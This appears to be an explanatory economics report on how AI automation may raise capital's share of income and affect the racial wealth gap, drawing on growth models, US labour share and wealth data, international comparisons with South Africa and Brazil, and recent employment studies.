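Automation can also raise the rate of return that owners earn on their capital. When firms want more machines to replace workers, they compete for capital and pay more to use it, unless savers supply enough extra capital to bring the price back down. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue in *Uneven Growth* that automation raises inequality by increasing the returns to wealth in this way. The same process can leave wages stagnant, and people at the bottom have little other income.

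Small differences in returns compound. A fortune that earns 5% a year and is never spent grows about 4.3-fold in 30 years, and at 7% it grows 7.6-fold. A household with no savings gains nothing from the higher return. In the 2021 working-paper version, Moll and colleagues report that the relevant measures of returns had risen over time, and that automation explains part of the observed trends in income and wealth inequality. That evidence concerns earlier waves of automation, and many other causes may have contributed. It shows that automation can widen the gap between owners and workers even while human labor is still needed. Different groups also earn different returns on their wealth, which matters for the racial gap.

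### A rising capital share that stops short of 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100%. If people's work keeps some value, reaching 100% would require capital to keep growing faster than labour forever. The return on each additional machine would therefore always have to exceed the return savers require plus depreciation. If it ever falls below that level, investment only replaces what wears out, and capital's share might stop at 60, 70 or 80%.

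With an elasticity of 2 in the formula, the hurdle determines whether capital keeps growing. If the starting capital stock equals one year's output, the yearly return on an extra machine starts at 30% and falls as machines multiply, but never below 9%. If savers require 3% and machines lose 5% of their value a year, the hurdle is 8%, so capital grows without end. If machines lose 10% a year, the hurdle is 13%, and capital per worker levels off at about 28 times its starting level, with capital receiving 69% of income.

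Albrecht thinks that AI hardware could lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete. The rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for people also shortens the machines' useful lives. Savers would require another 3%, so returns on the hardware would have to stay above 33% a year for ever.

Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be high enough to make this less of an obstacle, although they also expect faster depreciation. They think interest rates will probably be many times higher than 5%, and a robot factory that could build a copy of itself within a year would earn roughly 100% a year. Albrecht makes a stronger point when he asks how long such returns could last, because land, energy and materials are limited. But if land becomes the limit, its owners will collect the income. The owners of machines would then not take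 everything, but people who have only their labour to sell would still get nothing more.

Albrecht describes a second route to a labour share of zero, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes and labour becomes worthless however much capital there is. But in the formula above, perfect substitution (r = 1) keeps the wage at 0.70 however many machines there are. The labour share shrinks only because output grows, so this route also needs capital to keep growing.

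He is right that economies would spend a long time between today's split of income between capital and labor and any extreme, and that people would still earn wages during that time. He also argues that a tax on capital would end up lowering wages in this period, which matters for choosing remedies. Whether capital's share of income reaches 70% or 100% makes a large difference to whether hierarchies become permanent, because with 30% still going to workers, people without capital could earn, save and slowly catch up.

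### Work that only people can do

Some work may stay human because people want a person to do it, or because machines never become able to do it. In that case the Baumol effect would raise the pay of nurses, teachers and performers, and labour's share of income could rise.

Even so, a healthy labour share could hide a widening gap among workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which people build the AI. They distinguish three groups of workers:

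- Those whom AI can replace, such as translators and customer-service staff, have to compete with it on price. Their wages fall as AI becomes more productive, even though total output rises.
- Those who work alongside AI and cannot build it, such as doctors and teachers, see their wages rise in line with output.
- Those who can build AI, such as machine-learning engineers, see their wages rise faster than output.

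In this model, if AI companies compete with one another, the labour share of income stays at 100%, yet one group of workers becomes poorer while another pulls ahead. Whether this would widen racial gaps depends on which racial groups hold which jobs, as it did when pay for abstract work rose after 1980. The model relies on people continuing to build AI. If AI systems took over that work, the best-paid group would lose its advantage.

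### Cheap machines and short-lived machines

Another objection is that competition will make machines too cheap for their owners to grow very rich from them. The price of computing power has fallen for decades, and in Growiec and colleagues' model, AI software loses its share of income because it becomes so abundant.

But a falling price reduces the owners' share only if the quantity sold rises by less than the price falls, which depends on the elasticity of substitution. Trammell and Patel compare capital to water in a desert. If a few people own all the wells and keep digging more, water becomes so cheap that their total income falls, because people have only so many uses for it. A machine that can do any job has no such limit. Cheap machines also hold down the pay of anyone who competes with them, as they would for the translators in Jackson and Kanik's example.

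Rapid depreciation discourages people from accumulating capital. In Albrecht's argument, this protects the labour share, but only once machines no longer need labour. In Bond and Kremens' model, machines still need people to do the remaining tasks and a larger stock of machines raises wages, so rapid depreciation threatens the labour share. In their calibration, owners take all income if automation proceeds at 2.4% a year, and raising depreciation from 4.3% to 6% would lower that threshold to about 1.6%.

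Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, shows that rapid obsolescence can also leave people worse off on average. In his model, households save to protect themselves against losing skilled work. In one scenario, automation makes old equipment obsolete, workers struggle to retrain and few people own the gains, so total capital and consumption end up lower than they would without automation. In another, with larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and wider ownership, both end up higher. A rough comparison with US data puts the country near the boundary between the two. Bayraktar chose several key numbers as a stress test, so his results show which conditions matter and are not a forecast.

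### How quickly AI is automating work

The speed of automation is the most uncertain number here. Daron Acemoglu, who helped develop the theory of automation used in many of these models, made a well-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Bond and Kremens used his companion estimate, that AI would affect tasks worth about 5% of GDP over the same period, to get a speed of automation of 0.9% a year, the same as their estimate from past data.

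If Acemoglu is right, automation would stay well below the threshold. With Bond and Kremens' figures and an elasticity of 0.5, the share of GDP affected in a decade would have to reach about 13% to meet the threshold, and that pace would have to continue. This is less than three times Acemoglu's figure, and his calculations relied on studies of what AI could do around 2023, since when it has become far more capable. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the evaluation organisation METR that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, mostly for software tasks.

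The national statistics do not yet show a comparable jump. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average rate since the Second World War. In the third quarter itself, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but the rate in manufacturing was only 0.3%, and a single quarter is a weak guide. Firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology, so ordinary productivity growth in 2026 does not confirm Acemoglu's ten-year estimate, but it is evidence against the idea that AI has already automated a large part of the economy.

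### What happened to the labour share in 2025 and 2026

The US labour share, meanwhile, has fallen to record lows. The figures come from two main measures.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the labour share, which is the part of the value added by businesses outside farming that goes to workers in pay and benefits. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported a first estimate of 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives a slightly lower figure. That leaves about 47% for owners, up from an earlier reading of 44%. Labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter, so the labour share fell again unless prices fell at least as fast.

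The Commerce Department's measure of workers' share of income covers the whole economy, including government, and counts only employees' pay and benefits. These came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Employees received at least half in every year from 1929 to 2025 but are on course to receive less than half in 2026.

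Workers' pay is not keeping up with the value of what businesses produce, even though most people who want jobs have them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. This combination is close to what Krugman predicted from the AI boom, a falling labour share without a collapse in jobs, although the same pattern could arise without AI.

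The decline also started long before the boom. In Bond and Kremens' data, the labour share shrank by about 0.17% of its own value each year between 1970 and 2019. Economists have several explanations, each of which would raise the capital share even if no machine replaced a worker.

Rognlie found that housing and high profit margins, rather than productive machinery, accounted for much of the measured rise in the capital share. National income counts rent as income from capital, including an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay to live in their own homes. But housing cannot explain much of the record low in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor share series, which leaves out the value of living in one's own home.

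Market power is harder to rule out. A company with few competitors can charge well above its costs, and the extra profit goes to its owners even if it employs the same people and machines as before. AI may add to these profits. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, separates the ordinary return on robots, which competitors can push down by building more, from the fees that owners of AI models can charge because few others have comparable models. He assumes in his main simulations that these fees take about an eighth of output. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a company with a monopoly on AI keeps its price high, which raises its profits but slows the replacement of workers. A higher capital share could therefore mean that AI is spreading more slowly than it would under competition.

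Part of the change may also reflect accounting, because both measures use gross output or income, before subtracting depreciation. When firms buy more equipment that quickly goes out of date, as many are doing with AI chips, more of their income goes to replacing it. The labour share then falls even if owners have no more left to spend.

A 2025 study by Minniti and co-authors, cited by Growiec and colleagues, found that AI development lowered the labour share across European regions. This evidence is more direct than the American totals, which cannot separate AI from the other causes. The cause affects whether the decline is permanent. A government can bring down housing costs by allowing more building, or profit margins by breaking up monopolies, but neither policy would restore the value of people's work if firms no longer needed them.

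## Who owns the capital: wealth by race

White Americans have owned far more capital per person than Black Americans for as long as records have existed. Most of what narrowed the gap in the past depended on people's earnings.

### The wealth gap since 1860

In *Wealth of Two Nations*, Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues (2022) built the first continuous record of the white-to-Black wealth ratio, or average wealth per white American divided by average wealth per Black American. Their "white" group includes everyone who is not Black, because older sources rarely separate other groups. This has almost no effect on the ratio before 1970 and slightly understates the gap since then.

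No single source covers the whole period, so they joined several.

| Period | Main source |
|---|---|
| 1860 and 1870 | Census questions about the value of household property, counting enslaved people as owning nothing |
| 1870 to 1922 | Tax records from six southern states that listed Black and white owners separately |
| 1922 to 1940 | National estimates in Monroe Work's *Negro Year Book*, adjusted because tax assessors valued property below its market price |
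| 1950 onwards | The Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks American households about their assets and debts |

The tax records are the weakest part of the evidence. Black wealth in the six states grew by about 5.4% a year, and Derenoncourt and colleagues assumed the same rate for the whole country. As a check, they found that the value of property owned by Black churches, including those in the North, grew by 5.5% a year. For 1936, a separate government survey gives a white-to-Black wealth ratio of 9.1, against 8.9 in their series. Estimates for single years could be somewhat off, but the overall pattern looks reliable.

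The ratio of white to Black wealth per person was 56 to 1 in 1860, when about 89% of Black Americans lived in slavery. By 1870 it was 23 to 1. Slaveholders' loss of the wealth they had held in enslaved people explains about a quarter of that drop. The rest came mainly from growth in Black wealth, which tripled from about $13 to $39 per person. The ratio then fell to 10 to 1 by 1920 and 7 to 1 by the 1950s, and it is about 6 to 1 today. Black Americans make up about 12% of the population and own about 2.5% of the country's wealth.

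### How saving narrows a gap

Derenoncourt and colleagues explain this pattern with one equation, which they apply to each group separately:

next year's wealth = (1 + q) × (this year's wealth + s × income)

Here s is the share of income that the group saves, and q is its rate of capital gains, meaning how fast its assets rise in price. From this they derive how the ratio between the groups changes each year:

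growth of the ratio ≈ (white q − Black q) + (white saving ÷ white wealth − Black saving ÷ Black wealth)

Saving a given share of income raises a group's wealth by a larger percentage when the group has little wealth relative to its income. In 1870, white Americans had wealth equal to about six years of their income, and Black Americans about one. If both groups had saved 5% of their income, saving would have added less than 1% to white wealth that year and about 5% to Black wealth. The effect weakens as the poorer group's wealth grows relative to its income, which is why the white-to-Black wealth ratio fell quickly at first and then slowly.

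They then asked what would have happened if both groups had saved the same share of income and had the same rate of capital gains since 1870. They kept incomes on their actual paths, with Black income growing 2.3% a year and white income 2%. Because Black Americans started with almost no wealth, the white-to-Black wealth ratio would still have been about 3 to 1 in 2020, and it would be 1.4 to 1 even in 2200.

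The real wealth gap is twice as large as the model's gap when Black and white Americans have equal saving rates and capital gains. The model matches the real gap only if Black Americans saved 1.1 percentage points less of their income than white Americans and received capital gains 0.2 points lower. These differences are small, but they lasted 150 years. Derenoncourt and colleagues link them to the exclusion of Black people from banks, land and housing markets, and to the violent destruction of their property.

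### Why the gap stopped closing

Between 1960 and 1980, the white-to-Black wealth ratio fell by about 1.5% a year, faster than it would have if both groups had had the same rates of saving and capital gains. It stopped falling around 1980 and has since risen a little.

The white-to-Black wealth ratio stopped falling after 1980 partly because incomes stopped converging. Black income per person grew 0.45 percentage points a year faster than white income from 1950 to 1980, but slightly slower from 1980 to 2020. The larger change was in capital gains. The two groups had equal rates of capital gains from 1950 to 1980, but after that white Americans' rate was 0.65 points a year higher. Without this difference in capital gains, the ratio would have kept falling, even though Black Americans were still saving less.

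The difference in gains comes largely from what each group owns. The table shows average holdings per household between 1950 and 2020, in 2019 dollars.

| Asset | Black average | White average | White-to-Black ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $62,611 | $194,025 | 3.1 |
| Cash and similar | $7,196 | $54,391 | 7.6 |
| Private businesses | $11,248 | $113,216 | 10.1 |
| Shares, excluding pensions | $4,013 | $72,581 | 18.1 |

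Housing made up 59% of Black households' assets and 38% of white households', while shares made up 5% and 16%. Share prices have risen five times as much as house prices since 1950, so white households gained more from rising prices. Derenoncourt and colleagues held each group's 1983 assets fixed and let only prices change. The white-to-Black wealth ratio would have reached 8 by 2019 if only share prices had moved, and fallen to 4.7 if only house prices had. The actual ratio on this measure was 6.6.

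A good year for shares can therefore undo several years of slow progress in narrowing the racial wealth gap. Based on these portfolio figures and each group's debts, an 18% rise in share prices adds about 3.2% to average white wealth and 1.2% to average Black wealth, while a 5% rise in house prices adds about 2.1% and 3.9%. Black homeowners borrow more against their homes, which increases their percentage gains when prices rise but also their losses when prices fall and their risk of foreclosure.

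### What changes when wages shrink

Income comes partly from work and partly from wealth, so saving can also be split into two parts:

saving ÷ wealth = s × (earnings ÷ wealth) + s × r

Here r is the yearly income, such as rent or dividends, from each dollar of wealth. If both groups save the same share of their income and receive the same r, the second part is the same for both and cannot change the ratio of their wealth. All catching up comes from the first part, which is larger for the group with more earnings relative to its wealth.

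Under full automation, earnings become tiny compared with wealth, and the first part approaches zero. The white-to-Black wealth ratio would then stay where it was at that point, even if discrimination ended and both groups had the same access to investments. This would happen even if wages rose, as long as wealth grew faster for long enough.

If white households also kept their recent advantage in capital gains, the gap would grow. If the ratio of white to Black wealth started at 6 to 1 and white wealth grew 0.65 percentage points a year faster than Black wealth, the ratio would be about 8.3 to 1 after 50 years (6 × 1.0065⁵⁰). The table gives the result for other differences in growth.

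| White advantage in yearly growth | Ratio today | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 points | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.65 points | 6.0 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| 2 points | 6.0 | 16.1 | 43.5 |

These figures assume that neither group saves anything from earnings, that both reinvest the same share of the income from their wealth, and that the difference in growth never changes. They also leave out taxes, public payments, and gifts or marriages that move wealth between the groups. All of these could change, and the 0.65 figure comes from 40 years when stocks did unusually well.

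Derenoncourt and colleagues projected that if recent conditions continued, with both groups still saving from their earnings, the ratio of white to Black wealth would stay at 5.6 until 2050 and reach 8.4 only in 2200. If saving from earnings disappeared, the same white advantage in capital gains would raise the ratio from 5.6 to 8.4 in a little over 60 years.

The example probably overstates how fast poorer households' wealth would grow, because living costs take up a larger share of their returns. In 2025 the average white family had $1.7 million in wealth and the average Black family $242,500, according to the Urban Institute's *Nine Charts About Wealth Inequality in America* (2026). Suppose wealth earned 20% a year, in line with the high returns Trammell and Patel expect, and each family spent $40,000 a year on living costs. The white family could reinvest $300,000, or 17.6% of its wealth,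 and the Black family $8,500, or 3.5%. Unless governments covered basic living costs, the ratio would grow far faster than in the table.

Derenoncourt and colleagues calculated that Black Americans could also close the gap by 2050 through any one of three changes: capital gains of 5% a year against 2% for white Americans, a savings rate of 31%, or income growth of nearly 8% a year. Automation would make saving and earning more less useful as ways to catch up, and nobody has suggested a reason why it would give Black investors better returns than white ones.

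### Who owns what now

The newest figures come from the 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve published in October 2026. *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) reports each group's median wealth, the wealth of its middle household, in 2025 prices.

| Group | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $238,700 | $311,900 | $332,100 |
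| Black | $30,600 | $49,100 | $36,800 |
| Hispanic | $45,900 | $67,400 | $79,600 |
| Asian | No figure | $586,600 | $677,600 |

The ratio of white to Black median wealth rose from 6.4 in 2022 to 9.0 in 2025, though it had been as high as 10.7 in 2013. The survey covers only a few thousand families, so part of a three-year change in one group's median could be chance. But the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that Black families' income also fell, while the median income of all families rose by 7%. Lower income makes it harder to save and easier to fall into debt.

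In the United States, Asian households have higher average and median wealth than white households, but the Asian figures combine groups from very different backgrounds, some much poorer than others.

The racial gap in ownership also varies by type of asset. In 2022, 66% of white families owned shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, compared with 39% of Black families and 28% of Hispanic families, according to the Pew Research Center. Among families that owned any, the median holding was $67,800 for white families and $16,500 for Black families. The Census Bureau's *Households With a White, Non-Hispanic Householder Were Ten Times Wealthier* (2024) reported that in 2021 about 70% of white households and 39% of Black households owned their homes, while 66% of white households and 44% of Black households had retirement accounts. Black households were more likely to owe student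 loans and medical debt.

Private firms are the most unequally owned kind of capital. Black households' stakes in them were worth about $330 billion in 2024, or 1.8% of all American households' stakes, according to HBCU Money, a small financial news outlet. Black households held a larger share, 6%, of workplace retirement accounts with individual balances. *The Racial Wealth Divide And Black Homeownership*, by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which campaigns for fair lending, reports that home equity made up nearly half of Black net worth in 2022 and less than a fifth of white net worth.

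Rising share prices have therefore helped white households most. American households' shares rose in value by 18% in 2025, to $67.77 trillion, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The New York Fed's *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators* (Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues, 2026) found that wealth grew especially fast for white households from 2023 to the end of 2025, but at a similar rate across racial groups over the whole period from 2019. It predates the 2025 survey, so it estimates each group's holdings from older surveys. Its figures suggest that the relative gap held steady from 2019 to 2025, rather than that AI had begun to widen it.

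### Why AI gains reached private investors first

For most of the AI boom, the best-known AI developers were private companies, which choose who may invest in them. Amazon listed its shares in 1997, three years after its founding, at a value of about $440 million, so anyone with a brokerage account could share in nearly all of its later growth. OpenAI's value rose from about $29 billion in early 2023 to $500 billion by October 2025, and the public could not buy its shares directly during that time.

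Companies can stay private longer because large funds now have enough money to finance them, and because Congress in 2012 raised the number of shareholders a private company can have before it must publish its accounts. American securities rules reserve most private offerings for "accredited investors", who need more than $1 million in wealth, not counting their home, or an income above $200,000 a year ($300,000 for a couple). The rules are meant to protect people from losing money they cannot spare. About 18% of American households qualified in 2022. The median Black household, with $36,800 in wealth, much of it in a home, is far from qualifying.

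A family that meets the legal test for private investing still has to find a fund or company that will take its money. Venture capital funds usually take large sums from pension funds, universities and rich families, and founders often raise their first money from people they know. Wealthy people are more likely to have these contacts, so a group with few rich members hears about fewer opportunities.

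Private investments do not always return more than public ones. Most start-ups fail, funds charge high fees, and economists disagree about whether the average private fund beats the stock market. Some of the AI gains also reached ordinary shareholders, since Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation and Nvidia was publicly traded throughout. Public pension funds also invest in private companies, but a retired teacher with a fixed pension receives the same payment however well the fund does.

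This advantage for private investors could be temporary. In Growiec and colleagues' model, AI software companies eventually lose their share of income to hardware owners, some of which are already publicly traded companies. But by then, early investors could have moved their profits into hardware.

### The dispute over causes

Economists agree that the racial wealth gap is large but disagree about why it persists. The disagreement matters because automation would weaken some of the possible causes and strengthen others.

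*The Dynamics of the Racial Wealth Gap* (Aliprantis, Carroll and Young, 2021) models households that earn, save and leave money to their children, starting from the wealth gap of 1962. It concludes that the gap in earnings was the main reason the wealth gap was slow to close, and that differences in inheritances and in returns on savings mattered much less. It also finds that the effect of a one-time transfer of wealth to Black households would fade unless the earnings gap closed as well.

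Differences in earnings contribute to the racial wealth gap. The Urban Institute estimates that white men aged 61 to 65 in 2025 had earned an average of $3.4 million over their careers, and Black men $2.1 million. Families save mostly from what is left after paying for necessities, so a moderate gap in earnings can produce a larger one in wealth.

Boerma and Karabarbounis (2021), in *Reparations and Persistent Racial Wealth Gaps*, emphasize beliefs about investing. Families in their model judge investments by their own experience. Banks and markets shut Black families out for generations, so those families never saw risky investments pay off, and their descendants expect poor returns and start fewer businesses. In the model, a transfer that closed the wealth gap would not keep it closed, because recipients would still avoid high-return investments. Subsidies for Black entrepreneurs would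 do more to reduce the gap in the long run.

Darity and Lefebvre (2025) criticise what they call the Federal Reserve's view, that the racial wealth gap is smaller than people thought and mostly reflects income differences that come from choices about education and family. That view counts future Social Security and pension payments as wealth. Darity and Lefebvre argue that a promise of future income is not an asset, and that the gap in dollars grows even when these payments are included. They find that parents' wealth better captures how advantage passes from one generation to the next.

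Income differences account for about half of the wealth gap between Black and white households, according to an analysis by Derenoncourt and colleagues. They reweighted the Black households in the 2019 survey so that their incomes matched those of white households, and the white-to-Black ratio of average wealth fell from 6.6 to 3.6. Matching education alone reduced it only to 5.2. A large gap remains between families who earn the same. Even the estimate of half may overstate the role of income, because inherited wealth helps people get an education, take risks and find better jobs.

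The explanations imply different outcomes under full automation. If Aliprantis and his co-authors are right, AI would remove both the main force keeping the wealth gap open and the main way of closing it, since nobody would earn much from work. The existing gap would therefore stay. Their reason for expecting the effect of a transfer to fade would also disappear, so a transfer made shortly before full automation could have a much longer-lasting effect than one made today.

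If Boerma and Karabarbounis are right, the racial wealth gap would be more likely to grow, because people's incomes would depend on how they invested and pessimistic investors would fall further behind. Automatic investment in broad funds could help, because it doesn't require optimism. If Darity and Lefebvre are right, inheritance would almost entirely determine who owns capital. Their objection to counting Social Security as wealth would also become stronger, because payroll taxes on wages pay for most of it.

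### South Africa and Brazil

South Africa shows that wealth can stay in much the same hands after a complete change in political power. White people make up less than a tenth of the population. The apartheid government reserved most of the land and the best jobs for them until the country's first fully democratic election in 1994. A government audit in 2017 found that white people still owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals, while Black Africans owned 4%. In 2022 and 2023, households headed by a white person had on average 4.7 times the income of those headed by a Black African person.

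The economists Aroop Chatterjee, Léo Czajka and Amory Gethin estimate that the richest tenth of South Africans own about 86% of the country's wealth, and they find no sign that this share has fallen since apartheid ended. Black South Africans have been a majority of voters since then. This is evidence against the idea that political equality alone would close a wealth gap, although South African governments have mostly chosen not to take property without compensation.

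Brazil received more enslaved Africans than any other country and abolished slavery only in 1888. It never had a national system of segregation like apartheid, but a racial hierarchy has survived. According to the national statistics institute, white workers in 2021 earned about 75% more than Black workers and about 70% more than workers of mixed race. White people are about 43% of the population and own roughly four-fifths of the farms larger than 10,000 hectares. Brazil has no long-running survey of household wealth like the American one, so nobody can build a series comparable to Derenoncourt's.

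South Africa and Brazil have less capital per person than the United States, and few of the leading AI companies are based in either country. Rich South Africans and Brazilians can buy shares abroad, while poorer people there depend on local wages. AI could therefore widen the racial gap within such countries even if most of the new profits went to foreigners.

### Inequality within each group

Average wealth can be a poor guide to what most families in a group own. In 2025 the average white family had about five times as much wealth as the median white family, and the average Black family had nearly seven times as much as the median Black family. Average Black wealth rose between 2022 and 2025 while the median fell, so richer Black families gained while those in the middle lost wealth. Similarly, the growth of a Black upper and middle class in South Africa since 1994 has narrowed the racial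 gap in average income but left most of the poor no closer to the rich.

In the United States, too, the racial ranking by wealth holds on average, but the groups overlap considerably. The median Black household has less wealth than about 70% of white households, but more than the poorest quarter or so of them. The white average depends heavily on a small number of very rich people, and Derenoncourt and colleagues describe the wealthiest Americans as almost exclusively white. CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap* reports that the divide between rich and poor Americans is the widest in more than three decades. It cites the economist Mark Zandi, who attributes part of the divide to rising share prices.

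Most white families could not live on their capital either. At a 5% annual return, the median white household's wealth would bring in about $16,600 a year and the median Black household's about $1,800. Both figures include the value of a home, which produces no cash while the family lives in it. If wages disappeared, the typical family in either group would depend mainly on public payments. If everyone received the same payment, the gap between typical families could become much smaller while a few thousand fortunes kept widening the gap between the averages.

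## Which workers and places inside a country lose work first

Most families, white or Black, live mainly on wages, so it matters whose jobs AI takes over first, even if it eventually takes over all of them. Poorer groups have narrowed wealth gaps mostly by saving from earnings. If one group loses much of its work ten years before another, it loses ten years of that saving, and under full automation the group would have no later chance to make them up. A region that loses its employers early faces a similar problem.

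### Exposure and displacement

A job is exposed if AI could do some of its tasks. Exposure does not always lead to displacement, where employers need fewer people as a result. Spreadsheets could do in seconds what had taken an accounting clerk a day. Clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared, but accountants did not, as Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Workforce in motion*.

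White and Asian workers in the United States are more exposed to AI than Black and Hispanic workers, according to Monroe's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* (2025). The estimate comes from Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns's *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (2025). They measured a task's exposure by its share of the questions people ask Anthropic's AI model Claude, then used public surveys to identify who does those tasks.

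AI would probably narrow the racial gap in earnings if every exposed worker were displaced, but some become more productive and keep their jobs. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns therefore separate automation, where AI replaces a person's work, from augmentation, where it helps the person do it. Their measure leaves out robots because it is based on chatbot use, which doesn't cover physical tasks such as packing boxes.

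### McKinsey's projection to 2035

The McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility, part of the consultancy McKinsey & Company, tried to estimate displacement by race in a November 2026 study, *Advancing US economic mobility in the age of AI*. Its researchers broke about 900 occupations into activities and projected demand for labour in each occupation from 2025 to 2035, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026). They used census and labour statistics to identify who holds the jobs. They counted an automated hour of work as displaced if the employer then needs less labour, and as augmented if the worker uses the freed time productively.

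McKinsey expects automation to cut about 21% of current US work hours by 2035. It projects that machines will take over a similar share of each racial group's hours, but with different consequences for each group. The table combines figures from EconoTimes and Gioino (2026), *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*.

| Group | Share of automated hours displaced | Share of hours spent on physical work | Projected growth in total hours, 2025–2035 |
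|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 35% | 2.1% |
| Latino | 41% | 39% | 1.4% |
| White | 37% | 26% | 3.4% |
| Asian | 36% | No figure | 5.8% |

The differences come from the jobs people hold. Machines are most likely to replace people in tasks that are standardised, easy to check and harmless if done badly, such as answering a routine billing question. They are more likely to assist people with tasks such as adjusting a patient's medication. Black and Latino workers spend more of their time on the tasks where replacement is most likely. For example, McKinsey expects demand for postal mail sorters to fall by more than half, and Black workers hold 37% of those jobs, about three times their share of the workforce.

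These gaps are small. Of every 100 automated hours, Black workers would lose three more than white workers. The growth figures imply that white workers' total hours would rise by about 1.3% relative to Black workers' over ten years. If hourly pay stayed the same, the earnings gap would widen by the same amount. The growth figures are based on each group keeping its present mix of jobs, though that mix has changed a great deal since 1960.

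Losing a job could still harm Black and Latino workers more, because finding another good one is hard. Ramírez and colleagues, whose model underlies the racial estimates, project that automation will remove work equal to about 36 million jobs while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. About 11 million people (range 6 to 16 million) would have to change occupation. McKinsey estimates that Black and Latino workers are about 20% more likely than white workers to be among them.

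Only about one in seven of these people has what Ramírez and colleagues call a direct pathway, meaning a move into a growing occupation with little retraining and no pay cut. The share is about 10% among workers earning less than $38,000 a year and almost 40% in the top wage bracket. Nearly half face large skill gaps, lower pay or the need for extra qualifications, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential.

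Training, the usual answer to job loss, may not be enough. In months of fieldwork among Black job seekers and training organisations in Atlanta, Akanegbu (2026, *From Plantations to Platforms*) found that employers, colleges and officials were enthusiastic about teaching AI skills but largely ignored how insecure Black workers' jobs had been all along.

McKinsey's figures are all projections, and the company sells advice to firms on adopting AI. Ramírez and colleagues describe their own figures as "model outputs". In 2019, years before chatbots could write or program, McKinsey projected that automation would displace Black workers at a higher rate. More jobs are exposed now, including many that white and Asian graduates hold.

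An independent estimate supports McKinsey's point that exposure alone is a poor guide to who will suffer. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scored occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job, using factors such as savings, age, transferable skills and the local job market. Of 37.1 million highly exposed workers, 26.5 million were in occupations with a high capacity to adapt, and about 6.1 million were in occupations with a low capacity. Savings are part of the score, and the racial wealth gap means the typical Black family has less to draw on, which makes the same job loss harder to withstand.

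### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known study of actual employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used monthly payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers and found no widespread job loss by June 2026. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had grown by about 4%.

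Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Employment of young people in exposed jobs fell mostly because firms hired fewer beginners. Those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and there was no similar decline where they mainly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes better for knowledge taught in books and classrooms than for knowledge gained through experience.

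The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and their sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. Education made the most difference to the result: when they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work brought it to 8, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. But exposed jobs are often graduate jobs, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

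Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply to such critics that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and is now below its pre-pandemic level.

Evidence from abroad is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young exposed workers in Britain and the United States. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours and found effects close to zero up to 2024. AI was much weaker then, and Danish firms may have adjusted differently from American ones.

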